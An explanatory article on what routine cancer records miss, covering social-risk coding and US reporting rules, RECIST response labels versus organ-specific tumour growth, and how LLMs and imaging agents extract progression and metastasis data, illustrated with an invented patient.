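Hospital records rarely include Z codes, the diagnosis codes for social circumstances such as low income. Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts (2025), in *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, looked at the first hospital stay in 2022 of 7.07 million people on Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Only 2.1% had a Z code. Among the 1.25 million whose incomes were low enough for full Medicaid, the public insurance for poor Americans, the figure was 3.7%, although nearly all of them could have had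 the code for low income.

The codes were also unevenly spread. Chatterjee and colleagues compared patients within the same hospitals, using a score for other illnesses that weights each illness by its link to death in hospital:

| Patients | All | Low income (full Medicaid) | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of illness scores | 2.8% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Second quarter | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
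| Third quarter | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Highest quarter | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Admitted mainly for mental health or disability | 19.2% | 22.9% | 16.6% |
| Admitted for general medical care | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Admitted for surgery | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Among patients with the fewest serious illnesses, those on low incomes were about twice as likely to have a code as the others. Among the sickest, the two groups were almost equally likely to have one, so a code was little help in identifying poor patients. Metastatic cancer adds a lot to the illness score, so many patients like the invented woman are in the highest quarter.

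The share of patients with a code for social circumstances fell as their predicted risk of death within 30 days rose. Chatterjee and colleagues think that staff looking after very ill patients concentrate on the medical problems. Space may also play a part, because a Medicare inpatient claim has room for only 25 diagnoses. A model trained on these data could learn that being homeless or isolated protects people from dying. The study covered hospital patients with every kind of disease, so the rate for cancer outpatients may differ, but the 0.7% rate among surgical patients gives little reason to expect a much higher one.

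### What American rules now require

For a short time from January 2024, Medicare required hospitals to report what share of their adult inpatients they screened for social needs and what share of those screened had a need. The screening covered housing, utilities, personal safety, transport and food. It did not cover help at home, so a hospital could have complied fully without finding out that the invented patient lived alone.

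Medicare has since withdrawn most of this. According to a summary by the American Society of Hematology, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, dropped both screening measures from hospital reporting in its 2025 rules for inpatient care and gave cost as a reason. ICD10monitor's *Philosophical Changes from SDoH to Well-Being Measures* explains that, from the end of that year, hospitals would no longer have to ask the five questions or submit the answers. Coronis Health's *2026 IPPS Final Rule* reports that the same rules removed the measures for the 11 specialist cancer hospitals that Medicare pays under a separate system.

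ICD10monitor's *CMS removes SDoH reporting in OPPS CY 26 Final rule* reports that CMS then also removed the measures for hospital outpatient departments, rural emergency hospitals and surgical centres. This matters more for cancer, since most patients have their chemotherapy as outpatients. In May 2026, Chan and colleagues still described the requirement as having spread to outpatient care, though they added that the policy was changing. RACmonitor's *The Removal of SDoH from the 2026 Final Rule* reports that CMS has removed a similar measure for Medicare's accountable care organisations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care.

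Doctors could previously use the payment code G0136 to bill for assessing a patient's social risks with a standard questionnaire. CMS proposed to abolish the code, and the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) argued for keeping it. NASW records that CMS then kept the code number but changed its description. Since January 2026 the code has been for physical activity and nutrition, according to CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025).

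The Z codes still exist, but hospitals now have less reason to use them. Payers have never paid directly for recording one, though Chatterjee and colleagues note that outpatient doctors can bill for a more complex visit if they document social problems. For inpatients, the main exception was a group of ten codes for homelessness, inadequate housing and unstable housing, which counted as complications and could raise what Medicare paid for a hospital stay. AHIMA's *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026) lists all ten as losing that status on 1 October 2026. The new measures that CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) sets out for the 11 cancer hospitals cover malnutrition and planning for future care, not social needs.

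Individual states can still require more. California makes nurses document housing status at every hospital admission, and Adler-Milstein's team found more social data in the answers to inpatient nurses' questions than in any other part of UCSF's records. This suggests that staff fill in mandatory fields, although the evidence comes from one hospital system and mostly concerns one question.

In England, the National Health Service aims to offer cancer patients a holistic needs assessment, a conversation or questionnaire about practical, family, emotional and physical concerns, followed by a care plan. The national cancer dataset has fields for whether and when this happened, but the patient's answers stay in the local care plan, so they are not available to researchers or programs that work from the national dataset.

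### Finding social facts in the notes

Most of what clinicians record about patients' lives is in free text. Adler-Milstein cited a 2022 survey in which 81% of American physicians said they documented social factors in their notes, 61% in structured fields and 46% with diagnosis codes. The 46% could include doctors who used a Z code only once that year, which may be why it is so far above the rates in the claims data.

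Researchers have been extracting these facts with software for several years. AJMC's *New Study Details Frequency of SDOH Documentation Among Patients With Lung Cancer* (2022) reported on a system that found more than five million social details in nearly two million notes on lung cancer patients, written over a decade. That is about 2.5 mentions per note, but one patient's smoking or marriage can appear in dozens of notes. *Leveraging Innovative Electronic Health Record Data to Characterize Social Determinants of Health* (Tanaka, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) combined a screening questionnaire inside the record with software that reads social work notes, for cancer survivors in areas of long-term poverty.

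In a UCSF study, Sun and colleagues examined whether social work notes alone could predict treatment. They took 2,496 breast cancer patients seen between 2012 and 2021 who had such notes, and labelled each by whether they had ever received a targeted therapy (70% had). They replaced drug names in the notes with the word "drug". They trained several language models, smaller and older than today's LLMs, on 80% of the patients and tested them on 10%.

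The best model reached an AUROC of 0.721, which means it would score a randomly chosen patient who received targeted therapy above one who did not about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models using structured data on the same patients (demographics, marital status and smoking history) scored between 0.497 and 0.519, no better than guessing. So the notes contained information related to treatment that the structured fields did not. The test set had only about 250 patients, so the margin of error on 0.721 is roughly 0.06 in either direction, and the differences between the language models mean little.

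The researchers tested what the best predictions relied on by deleting the words for one topic at a time from the test notes and measuring how much worse the model did. Deleting words about abuse, risk of death and social support hurt the predictions most. Deleting words about money had little effect, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that social workers may write about money less often or less explicitly. A simpler model that knew only which topics came up in a patient's notes could not predict treatment, so the details in the notes must have mattered.

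Sun and colleagues conclude that treatment differed because of social factors, but their data are too limited to show this. The model had no information about the tumour, which largely determines whether a targeted drug can work. "Risk of death" may well identify women with advanced cancer, which is a medical factor rather than a social one. The study used the National Cancer Institute's definition of targeted therapy. The institute's lists have included hormone drugs such as tamoxifen, and a share as high as 70% suggests that many of the women were taking one. In that case, the model was partly predicting whether a tumour responds to hormones.

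Another difficulty is that the researchers used notes from any date, including after treatment began, so a social worker's remark about a patient's tiredness or hospital visits could have revealed the treatment. They acknowledge this, and that masking drug names may not remove every clue, but they got similar results from notes that never mentioned a drug. A fairer test would use only notes from before the treatment decision and add stage and receptor status, to see whether the social notes still improved the prediction.

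The gap between patients' own answers and their records at UCSF suggests that many social facts never reach the notes. Text extraction would help the invented patient only if a nurse or social worker had noted that she was alone.

### Why a postcode cannot stand in for a patient

Almost every record contains an address, so researchers often use it to estimate a patient's missing social circumstances. They look up the postcode in an index of poverty, education and housing, and give everyone in that postcode the same score. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024) recommend this in their review, *Bias in medical AI*, which lists public data among the ways to make up for missing social information, and postcodes as a stand-in for income and social position.

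Adler-Milstein described two studies that tested the use of area data to identify patients with social risks. The first covered more than 35,000 patients at American clinics that serve people with little money or insurance. Almost 30% reported at least one social risk, and 42% of those patients lived in areas that did not count as disadvantaged, so a program that relied on area data alone would have missed more than 4,000 of them. In the second, which covered people with private Medicare plans, area data and individual data agreed in 53% to 77% of cases, depending on the comparison.

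The study's lower figure, 53% agreement, is in the range that chance could produce. Suppose that 30% of patients have a social risk and 30% live in areas marked as deprived, but the two are unrelated. Then 9% of patients will be positive on both measures (0.3 × 0.3) and 49% will be negative on both (0.7 × 0.7), so the measures will agree for 58% of patients by chance. The real shares in the study may have been different.

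Postcodes are useful for facts about places, such as the invented patient's distance from the hospital. With a bus timetable, a program could also work out whether she could get there by nine in the morning. But if she has retired to a prosperous village, a deprivation index would make her seem less deprived than she is. Adler-Milstein thought area data were probably better than nothing, "but it is definitely not going to solve the whole problem".

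Commercial data on individuals are an alternative. *A novel machine learning-based cancer-specific cardiovascular disease risk score* (2025) combined a postcode index with personal data from LexisNexis, a company that compiles legal and public records, in a model for patients with breast, bowel or lung cancer. Such records describe the individual patient, but they cover property and court cases better than whether someone could visit to help with a pump. Patients who chose not to mention their debts at the clinic might also be unhappy to learn that a risk model included them.

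### Whether AI should have this information

Some people would rather keep social facts away from software altogether, and their worry is reasonable. Patients with social problems have often received less treatment, partly because of prejudice and poor insurance. A model trained on past decisions may recommend less treatment for such patients, and a clinician could mistake its advice for a plan tailored to the person. Even without software, a doctor who reads "noncompliant", the label Gwen Darien objected to, may decide that the patient is not worth the trouble of a demanding regimen.

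Cross and colleagues expect a model without data on social circumstances to be less accurate for patients whose health depends heavily on them. For the invented patient, a program without data on her home life may recommend the pump every time, and each time somebody has to remember why it won't work. Leaving the field blank does not guarantee equal treatment either. The UCSF models had no list of social problems, but could still pick up differences between patients from the wording of notes. Addresses, missed appointments and insurance types can give a model similar hints.

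Chan and colleagues report that cancer programmes that routinely screened for social needs did better at giving timely drug treatment after surgery for breast, colon and lung cancer. Screening may not be the cause, since a well-staffed programme is likely to be good at both screening and timely treatment. The programmes also had people who could act on the answers, which software alone does not provide.

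The argument depends largely on how the software may use social facts. It could use "lives alone" to arrange a nurse or transport, or to recommend a weaker treatment, and only the second use carries the danger that critics describe. A hospital can check for this by running each case with and without the social facts. If the recommended treatment changes, the software should have to identify the practical obstacle, and a clinician should first ask whether somebody could remove it. This check would miss a model that had already inferred the patient's circumstances from other parts of the record, so the hospital would also need to compare recommendations across groups of patients with similar tumours.

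The wording of the entry matters too. "Lives alone, elderly" may lead a clinician or a model to assume that the hypothetical patient could not manage a difficult treatment. "Nobody to disconnect the pump; would accept a visiting nurse" gives the obstacle and a way round it, and takes about as long to type.

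## How the tumour is changing, organ by organ

The oncologist also wrote "stable disease" in the invented patient's note, although over four months her liver deposit grew from 30 to 42 mm and her lung deposit shrank from 40 to 24 mm.

Tumour dynamics means how the size and number of a patient's deposits change over time. Overall progression means that the cancer as a whole has got worse. Organ-specific progression means that it has grown in one organ, regardless of changes in other organs, and a mixed response means that some deposits are shrinking while others grow. The invented patient has a mixed response, with organ-specific progression in the liver, but by the usual rules she has no overall progression.

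### From diameters to one label

The usual rules are RECIST, short for Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumors. Cancer trials use them to turn scan measurements into a judgement on the treatment. Under the current version, 1.1, a radiologist works through these steps:

1. On the scan before treatment, choose up to five deposits to follow, with at most two in any one organ. These are the target lesions, and each must measure at least 10 mm (15 mm for a lymph node).
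2. Measure the longest diameter of each target, or the shorter one for a lymph node, and add the measurements up.
3. List all other disease, such as smaller deposits or fluid in the abdomen, as non-target. It counts, but nobody adds it to the sum.
4. On each later scan, measure the same targets again, check whether the non-target disease has clearly grown, and look for new deposits.
5. Compare the new sum with the sum before treatment to judge response, and with the smallest sum so far to judge progression.

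The thresholds in the table come from *Regarding RECIST in retrospective studies* (Wu, Schwartz and Bates, 2025), except for the 5 mm minimum, which comes from the fuller account in *LesionAgent* (Rokuss, Valanarasu and colleagues, 2026). The last column applies the thresholds to the invented patient's first scan on treatment, using her earlier sum of 70 mm.

| Label | Rule | Her sum would have to be |
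|---|---|---|
| Complete response | All deposits have disappeared | 0 mm |
| Partial response | Sum at least 30% below the sum before treatment, with no new deposits and no growth of non-target disease | 49 mm or less |
| Progressive disease | Sum at least 20% and at least 5 mm above the smallest so far, or a new deposit, or clear growth of non-target disease | 84 mm or more |
| Stable disease | Anything else | Between 49 and 84 mm |

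Her sum fell from 70 to 66 mm, or 6%, so the label is stable disease. If the radiologist applied the same thresholds to each organ separately, the liver would count as progressive disease (up 12 mm, or 40%) and the lung as a partial response (down 40%).

If both deposits kept changing at the same pace for another four months, her disease would still be labelled stable. The liver deposit would measure 59 mm and the lung deposit 14 mm, a sum of 73 mm, which is only 11% above the smallest sum so far. The liver deposit would be almost twice as wide as at the start and, if it is roughly round, would have more than seven times the volume. A new deposit would change the label at once, but an existing one can grow for a long time without changing it if another is shrinking.

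RECIST works well for comparing drugs across groups of patients, which is what trials mostly need. The European cancer trials organisation EORTC tested it on targeted drugs, partly because different tumours in the same patient might react differently to them. EORTC's *RECIST disease assessment is effective for targeted treatment* (2019) describes a database of 50 trials with more than 23,000 patients and concludes that the rules suit these drugs as well as classical chemotherapy. That is good evidence about averages, but it cannot show whether one woman should have an operation on her liver.

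The thresholds also mean less for an individual patient than the labels suggest. *Changes in RECIST tumour measures correlate linearly with survival* (ecancer, 2023) covers patients in the American trial SWOG S1609 who received checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. Their survival varied linearly with the percentage change in the sum, with no jump at the category boundaries, and an earlier analysis found the same for chemotherapy. On this evidence, a patient whose sum fell by 29% has much the same outlook as one whose sum fell by 31%, although only the second is classed as having a response.

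According to *A RECIST 1.1 Primer for Oncologic Imaging in Clinical Drug Trials* (2021), the reported result is a single category for each scan date, but trial staff commonly record the findings on target, non-target and new lesions in tracking forms. Researchers can go back to those forms and analyse the organs separately. *Differences in sensitivity to new therapies between primary and metastatic breast cancer* used measurements from a trial database to calculate change as one sum per patient, as a separate sum for each location, and for each tumour. Separate sums for each location would give +40% and −40% for the invented patient, but nobody could calculate them from the words "stable disease" in her record.

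### What the liver deposit would change in her treatment

A doctor who had only the label would probably continue the same plan. With the two measurements, the doctor could ask whether the liver deposit could be removed surgically, destroyed with heat or controlled with focused radiotherapy, and whether the patient should meanwhile stay on the drugs that are shrinking the lung deposit. The doctor could also consider whether a liver biopsy would find a mutation that makes the cancer there resistant.

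The tablets supply the same drug as her pump, and the liver deposit grew for four months on that drug, so there is little reason to expect switching to them to stop its growth.

Local treatment of the growing deposits can help in at least some cancers. The CURB trial (Tsai and colleagues, 2024) included 106 people with metastatic lung or breast cancer that was growing in no more than five places. Half received focused radiotherapy to those places in addition to standard care. The median time until the cancer grew again or the patient died was 7.2 months with the radiotherapy and 3.2 months without it. Nearly all of the benefit was in lung cancer (10.0 months against 2.2), and the breast cancer patients gained almost nothing (4.4 against 4.2). The trial did not include colon cancer, so it does not show whether radiotherapy would help with the deposits in the invented patient's liver, but her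 doctors would need more than the label to even consider the question.

Where a cancer spreads can matter as much as how much it grows. *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* points out that spread to the brain has a distinct prognosis, changes treatment and determines eligibility for many trials. A small new deposit in the brain usually matters more than a larger change in a lymph node, regardless of the change in the sum of diameters.

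### Why routine records lack the measurements

Researchers at Flatiron Health tried to apply RECIST to ordinary records in *Generating Real-World Tumor Burden Endpoints from Electronic Health Record Data* (Griffith, Tucker and colleagues, 2019). Trained chart reviewers read the radiology reports of 26 patients with advanced lung cancer, from before treatment and from the first scan afterwards. They looked for named target lesions and, where a report named none, could pick suitable deposits themselves. The researchers left out RECIST's finer rules, such as the one about lymph nodes.

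Even with these allowances, the reviewers could establish whether the cancer had progressed for only six of the 26 patients (23%). The researchers blamed missing data and unclear radiology reports. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 11% to 42%, but even 42% would be too low for research or for training a model.

A trial protocol fixes the scan dates, but in routine care the doctor chooses them. In *Concordance of real-world versus conventional progression-free survival from a phase 3 trial*, treating physicians decided when to assess the tumours of women in the routine-care group, generally without using RECIST. This matters because growth often shows on a scan before a patient feels it. *Predictive Value of Clinical Judgment of Tumour Progression in Phase II Trials* compared doctors' judgements, based on symptoms and examination, with scans of the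 same trial patients. The doctors had suspected 28 of the 75 progressions shown on the scans (37%). When they suspected progression and a scan was available, they were right in 28 of 29 cases.

A late scan usually means a late recorded date of progression. *Checkpoint Inhibition for Metastatic Urothelial Carcinoma After Chemotherapy* reports that a group of patients with bladder and urinary tract cancer went almost six months without recorded progression, whereas comparable trials had found no more than 2.1 months. The researchers attributed the difference to the small number of patients and to scans that did not follow the trials' three-month schedule. The difference is not good evidence that the drugs worked better outside trials.

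The obstacles Wu and colleagues list include changes in the body regions scanned and the type of scan. They also note that different radiologists read successive scans and often measure different tumours. If one radiologist measures a deposit at the top of the liver in March and another measures one at the bottom in July, the record has two liver measurements but doesn't show whether either deposit changed size. A radiologist may also write only that the liver disease has "increased slightly", which is enough for the clinic visit but gives no number.

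In one oncology record system described in *Leveraging Large Language Models and Survival Analysis for Early Prediction of Chemotherapy* (2026), 97% of the oncologists put clinical findings about the cancer in their written notes, but such notes tend to give little detail on tumour size. Flatiron Health's *Is the cancer better or worse?* describes them as the doctor's impression of how the patient is doing, perhaps with a summary of scans and blood tests.

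Researchers sometimes leave out the reports that contain measurements. *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records*, a Canadian study of stage 4 breast and bowel cancer, used only physicians' notes. The cancer centre in Manitoba kept radiology reports as PDFs, and when the researchers converted them to text, the lines from neighbouring columns ran together. The invented patient has one of these cancers, and the 42 mm measurement would have been in one of the reports the study left out.

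### Seven datasets, one protocol

The best evidence on what routine records contain comes from a project of the American group Friends of Cancer Research. In *Evaluation of Real-World Tumor Response Derived From Electronic Health Record Data Sources*, McKelvey, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues (2024) asked seven companies that sell or analyse health record data to follow the same protocol. Each company drew a random sample of patients with metastatic lung cancer on a first course of platinum chemotherapy, and the samples totalled 1,380 patients.

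| What the dataset held | Share of patients | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Any scan images | 35% on average | 1.5% to 98% in the four datasets that had any |
| At least one scan report | Median 97% | 67.5% to 100% |
| Scan reports from both before and after treatment began | Median 75% | 55% to 85.6% |
| A clinician's assessment of response | Median 77.5% | 74% to 88.3% |
| More than one such assessment | Median 44.5% | 32% to 61% |

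Only two of the seven companies had images good enough for an independent radiologist to read again. The companies cited privacy, contracts and compliance as obstacles, and linking images to the record takes storage and technical work that some hospitals cannot manage. McKelvey and colleagues therefore used the clinicians' assessments, which were the most consistent part of the data. Most patients with an assessment had two, which is too few to follow how a tumour changes over a long treatment.

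The clinicians' labels did not match trial labels. A median of 46.5% of patients counted as responders, compared with 19.4% and 38.4% in two trials of similar chemotherapy. Only 11.5% had stable disease as their best result, compared with 51% and 37% in the trials. The researchers attribute this to doctors who may call any shrinkage a partial response, while RECIST requires 30%. A model trained on routine labels and tested on trial labels would appear to make mistakes where the two sources only define response differently.

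The project had a category for mixed response, but it ranked a mixed response below progressive disease when choosing a patient's best result, and counted it as the end of any earlier response. The invented patient's classification could therefore vary widely depending on how her oncologist described the same scan. Her oncologist wrote "stable disease", so she is classed as stable. If the oncologist had written "mixed response", she would rank below a patient whose whole cancer was growing. If the oncologist had written that the lung was responding well and left out the liver, a reviewer could easily have recorded a partial response.

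A median of 22.5% of patients had no tumour assessment. In every dataset, they survived for less time than any other group, including patients whose tumours had been assessed and had not responded. Some probably became too ill for a scan or moved to another hospital, and others stopped treatment because of side effects.

It is less clear how closely clinicians' assessments agree with measured ones for the same patient. Ma, Bellomo and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance of Clinician-Documented and Imaging Response*, compared the tumour responses doctors documented in stage 4 lung cancer with a central reading of the images and found only moderate agreement. Wu and colleagues cite disagreement on progression in up to 29% of cases, even when researchers add the clinician's assessment to the reports. They prefer to use the date treatment stopped, though this stand-in also has problems.

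### Dating a progression

Software is best at finding the date on which a doctor recorded that the cancer had grown. Researchers call this real-world progression, a worsening judged from routine records and not from trial measurements. After RECIST failed, Griffith and colleagues had people look for progression in the charts of 200 patients, once starting from the radiology reports and once from the clinicians' notes. Either way, they found at least one progression for 87% of patients, and the dates matched 90% of the time. Median progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, was 4.9 months from the reports and 5.5 months from the notes.

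An LLM can now do most of this work. *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025) compared one with Flatiron's expert reviewers across 14 cancers. The LLM came close to the experts on whether and when a cancer had progressed, and the two sets of data gave nearly identical progression-free survival. Flatiron has a commercial interest in the result, but it also has ten years of human-reviewed charts to test against, which few others have.

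The company's earlier software had failed to handle dates. Cohen told Borfitz that a chart is full of them, and some refer to the past, some to future plans and some to something else. The LLM still did worse in endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. It confused the tests that doctors order when they first diagnose advanced disease with tests that show advanced disease getting worse, and human reviewers found the same cases hard. In prostate cancer, a rise in the blood marker PSA can be the first sign of progression. *Customization of a large language model approach* describes how Flatiron's researchers adapted the method to include PSA.

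Similar averages can hide errors in individual patients' progression dates, because a date that is too early for one patient can cancel out one that is too late for another. Varma, Yenukoti and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning–Enabled Workflow to Estimate Real-World Progression-Free Survival*, checked accuracy patient by patient, using an older kind of language software. They studied women with metastatic breast cancer who were starting a standard drug combination. The software judged 98.2% of individual sentences correctly. It was correct for 88% of patients, meaning that it either came within 30 days of a human reviewer's date or agreed that there had been no progression. In 100 patients who were also checked by hand, median progression-free survival was 25 months by hand and 22 months by software. At a second hospital, with 63 patients, patient-level accuracy was 90.2%.

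The estimates depended more on which documents were used than on whether a person or a machine read them. In the full group of 316 women, Varma and colleagues estimated progression-free survival of 30 months from radiology reports alone and 23 months from clinic notes alone. Griffith and colleagues had found a much smaller gap in lung cancer, in the opposite direction. A doctor may record progression on the basis of symptoms or blood tests before a scan confirms it, or may wait for a second scan after a radiologist has reported growth. Bone disease, which is common in breast cancer and hard to measure, may add to the difference.

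Radiologists also disagree on progression dates, even with the images in front of them. In large trials, two radiologists often read every scan without knowing the treatment, and a third settles their disagreements. Beaumont, Cantini and colleagues (2026), in *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?*, studied differences between two such readers' progression dates and traced them to target lesions, non-target lesions and new lesions. It is unreasonable to expect software that reads a secondhand summary to agree with a reference date more closely than two radiologists agree with each other.

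Most of this success concerns overall progression. Flatiron counts a progression only if a treating clinician has confirmed it, and has the LLM read mainly clinic notes. Cohen explains that a radiologist who has never met the patient may misjudge a finding, and that too many documents make the model worse. For the invented patient, a perfect program of this kind would correctly report that her oncologist had recorded no progression, and the dataset would omit the liver growth described in the radiologist's report.

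### Naming the organ

LLMs are also good at finding which organs contain metastases, as long as a report mentions them. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, run on a Swiss hospital's own computers, on 300 of the hospital's German-language radiology reports. The models had to decide whether each report described a metastasis in each region of the body. The best model was right 97.6% of the time and the human coders 98.4%.

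Most regions in most reports have no metastasis, so these figures overstate performance at finding metastases. Of the 2,634 answers, 2,441 were "no", and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 92.7%. Judging by the study's other figures, the best model found about three quarters of the regions that had metastases, while the human coders found about nine in ten. Most of the errors were in the lungs and lymph nodes, where radiologists often use cautious wording. The method slightly favoured the humans, because the researchers normally treated an answer as correct when both coders gave it. Larger and newer models would probably do better, but the hospital's computers could not run the largest ones.

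*Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* found that the registry fields for metastasis were missing or unknown for 675 of 1,260 lung cancer patients (54%) at one American centre. An LLM that read the clinical notes identified metastases with an F1 score of 0.82 for the liver and 0.79 for bone. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. In a small sample of patients with no usable registry entry, the LLM's answers on whether the cancer had spread agreed with a manual check 90% of the time.

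But these tasks are about whether a deposit exists, and for the invented patient we need to know whether it has grown. The lung cancer study's main test used notes from within 30 days of diagnosis, so it could not follow an organ over time. Passweg and colleagues asked about growth only for the report as a whole. A table built from their answers would show metastases in her liver and lung both before and after treatment, but not which organ is getting worse and which is getting better.

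ecancer's *New AI tool identifies cancer outcomes using radiology reports* describes an earlier model that learned from human-labelled reports to identify whether the cancer was worsening or improving and whether it had spread to particular sites. The team then applied it to another 15,000 reports on 1,294 patients. But a cancer that is worsening and has spread to the liver may be worsening elsewhere. A program needs to link each change to its organ, sentence by sentence, and keep opposite changes in the same report separate. LLMs that can read "the hepatic lesion has enlarged, the pulmonary lesion has regressed" should manage this easily, but researchers have mostly tested them on other questions.

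### Measuring the rate

It is already harder to extract whether a cancer is growing, shrinking or stable than where it is. Passweg and colleagues asked the models to give each report one label: response, stable disease, progression or not applicable, with response divided into complete and partial for PET-CT scans. The human coders were right 86.0% of the time and the best model 78.3%. The two groups of coders agreed with each other on only 76.2% of reports.

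The models rarely missed a progression, and more than 98% of their "no progression" labels were correct. However, only 70% to 77.5% of their "progression" labels were correct, compared with 96.6% for the humans. Accuracy was lowest for stable disease, at 74.1% for the humans and 58.6% for the best model. The labels did not include a mixed response, so a coder with the invented patient's report would have had to pick one of the others.

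A model can do better when it only has to recognise reports of worsening written in one hospital's style. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model trained on clinical oncology data predicts cancer progression*, built an oncology model at Memorial Sloan Kettering and tested it on the short conclusions of 39,319 radiology reports. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 at recognising progression, but this score does not measure how fast the tumours grew.

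To calculate a rate, software needs the size of the same deposit on two dates. If a deposit is round and grows steadily, the time in which its volume doubles is

T = t × ln 2 ÷ (3 × ln(d₂ ÷ d₁)),

where d₁ and d₂ are its diameters and t is the time between the scans. For the invented patient's liver deposit, d₁ is 30 mm, d₂ is 42 mm and t is four months, so T is about 2.7 months. For the lung deposit the same formula gives a negative number, because the deposit is halving in volume, about every 1.8 months.

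Where a report gives the sizes, a model can usually copy them. The review *Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy* cites a test in which GPT-4 extracted the features of lung tumours from CT reports with 98.6% accuracy. The remaining difficulty is matching deposits between reports. A program has to work out, for example, that "segment 7 lesion" in March and "the known right lobe metastasis" in July are the same deposit. This is easy when each organ has only one deposit, as in the invented patient, but it may be impossible from the text when there are nine in the liver.

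The measurements are uncertain too. According to Rokuss and colleagues, two expert readers can differ by about 30 percentage points in either direction on the change in a single lesion. A second radiologist who looked at the invented patient's liver scans might therefore report growth of between 10% and 70%, which would mean a doubling time of between 1.7 and 9.7 months. Two scans are enough to show that the liver deposit is growing and the lung deposit is not, but estimating a useful growth rate takes a third scan, or at least the same reader using the same method on both.

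### Measuring the scans themselves

Software that works directly on the images avoids the gaps in the reports, and it has improved quickly. Rokuss and colleagues describe the most complete attempt so far, an agent that reads a patient's whole series of CT scans. It combines an LLM with existing imaging models. One imaging model proposes deposits, and the LLM looks at slices of the scan and accepts or rejects each one. Other imaging models align the next scan with the first, find each deposit again and trace its outline. The agent keeps a table of every deposit at every visit, and ordinary program code, not the LLM, measures the diameters and applies RECIST.

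Much of the design is meant to catch mistakes. A second model traces each deposit again, and if the two diameters differ by more than 5 mm or 30%, whichever is larger, the LLM has to compare the outlines and choose. Before it accepts a new deposit, it has to look at the same spot on the first scan, because most apparent new deposits are old ones that the software missed. The precautions seem to work. When the team linked the same imaging models with fixed rules and no agent, the system reported a false progression at 33 of 56 follow-up scans, compared with two for the agent.

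On clinical scans that radiologists had measured, the agent gave the same response label as the radiologists at 20 of 23 follow-ups, including all four at which the response changed. That is a small sample, and the team had used the same 14 patients while writing the agent's instructions. The four sets of scans used to test the complete process included only 73 patients in total. Radiologists are also an imperfect standard, since Rokuss and colleagues note that two of them choose the same target lesions in only 41% of patients.

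Other evidence is limited. *Artificial Intelligence for RECIST-Based Radiologic Treatment Response Assessment in Solid Tumors*, a 2026 systematic review, found that AI could assign RECIST labels accurately from images or reports, but few studies met its criteria and many had not tested their software at other hospitals. Most studies also judge the software by the final RECIST label, so a program that overlooked both changes in the invented patient and measured 30 mm and 40 mm again would be counted as correct.

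The table of deposits is therefore more useful than the label derived from it. Because the agent follows each deposit separately and records its organ, its table for the invented patient would have one row for the liver, with 30 and 42 mm, and one for the lung, with 40 and 24 mm. Her hospital has the images needed to make this table, but a research company that received only her record probably would not. The scans would not have to leave the hospital, because the agent can use an open-weight LLM that runs on the hospital's own computers. With that model, its F1 score for detecting deposits was 73%, against 78% with the commercial Anthropic model that the team mainly used.

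## Why this treatment was chosen

A complete table of the invented patient's deposits would show how her cancer changed, but not why her oncologist moved her from a pump to tablets. Clinical rationale means the considerations that actually led clinicians to choose one option over the others. People also use the term for anything a doctor writes in support of a treatment, and so treat four separate things as one.

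| | What it is | For the invented patient | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the doctor ordered | Stop the pump, start capecitabine | The chemotherapy order and the note |
| Justification | What the doctor writes for a payer, a court or a critical colleague | Metastatic colon cancer, "stable disease" | The note and the insurer's form |
| Reason | What in fact weighed | Nobody at home can help with the pump | The oncologist's memory |
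| Rejected options | What the doctor considered and turned down | The pump with a visiting nurse, if anyone raised it | Nowhere |

A true justification for a treatment may not be the reason the doctor chose it. An insurer may pay for capecitabine because the patient has metastatic colon cancer, but another patient with the same diagnosis may still be on the pump. The justification only has to show that the treatment was acceptable, while the reason has to explain why the doctor preferred it to something else. The reason therefore often makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know the rejected options. For example, "Nobody at home can help" doesn't explain the choice of capecitabine unless the reader knows that the alternative was a pump.

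The justification a doctor records is sometimes the real reason for the decision. It probably is when a scan shows new deposits and the doctor writes "progression, stop treatment". But a note whose justification differs from the real reason looks just the same.

### What tumour boards write down

American cancer programmes have no general standard for writing up a tumour board discussion. *Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Documentation* (Riner, Alobuia and colleagues, 2026) examined what six boards at Ohio State University's cancer centre filed for 991 patients in the first half of 2024. Of these patients, 51.7% had a separate note of the meeting. The share was 97.0% for colorectal cancer, where the team used a template, and 5.5% for breast cancer, where the team kept its discussions in a database outside the medical record.

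Almost all the notes (99.2%) gave the board's recommendation. Fewer listed the information the board had looked at (58.0%), and only 11.3% stated the question the doctors had brought to the meeting, which amounts to 58 notes for 991 patients. The audit had no category for why a board preferred one option or what it had turned down. It also did not cover remarks about the meeting in ordinary clinic notes, so the records probably contain somewhat more than these figures suggest.

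The researchers could still assign a type of question, such as a review of the treatment plan, to nearly every case with a note, presumably by reading the rest of the chart. A careful reader can often work out what the doctors were asking, but it is harder to tell why they answered as they did.

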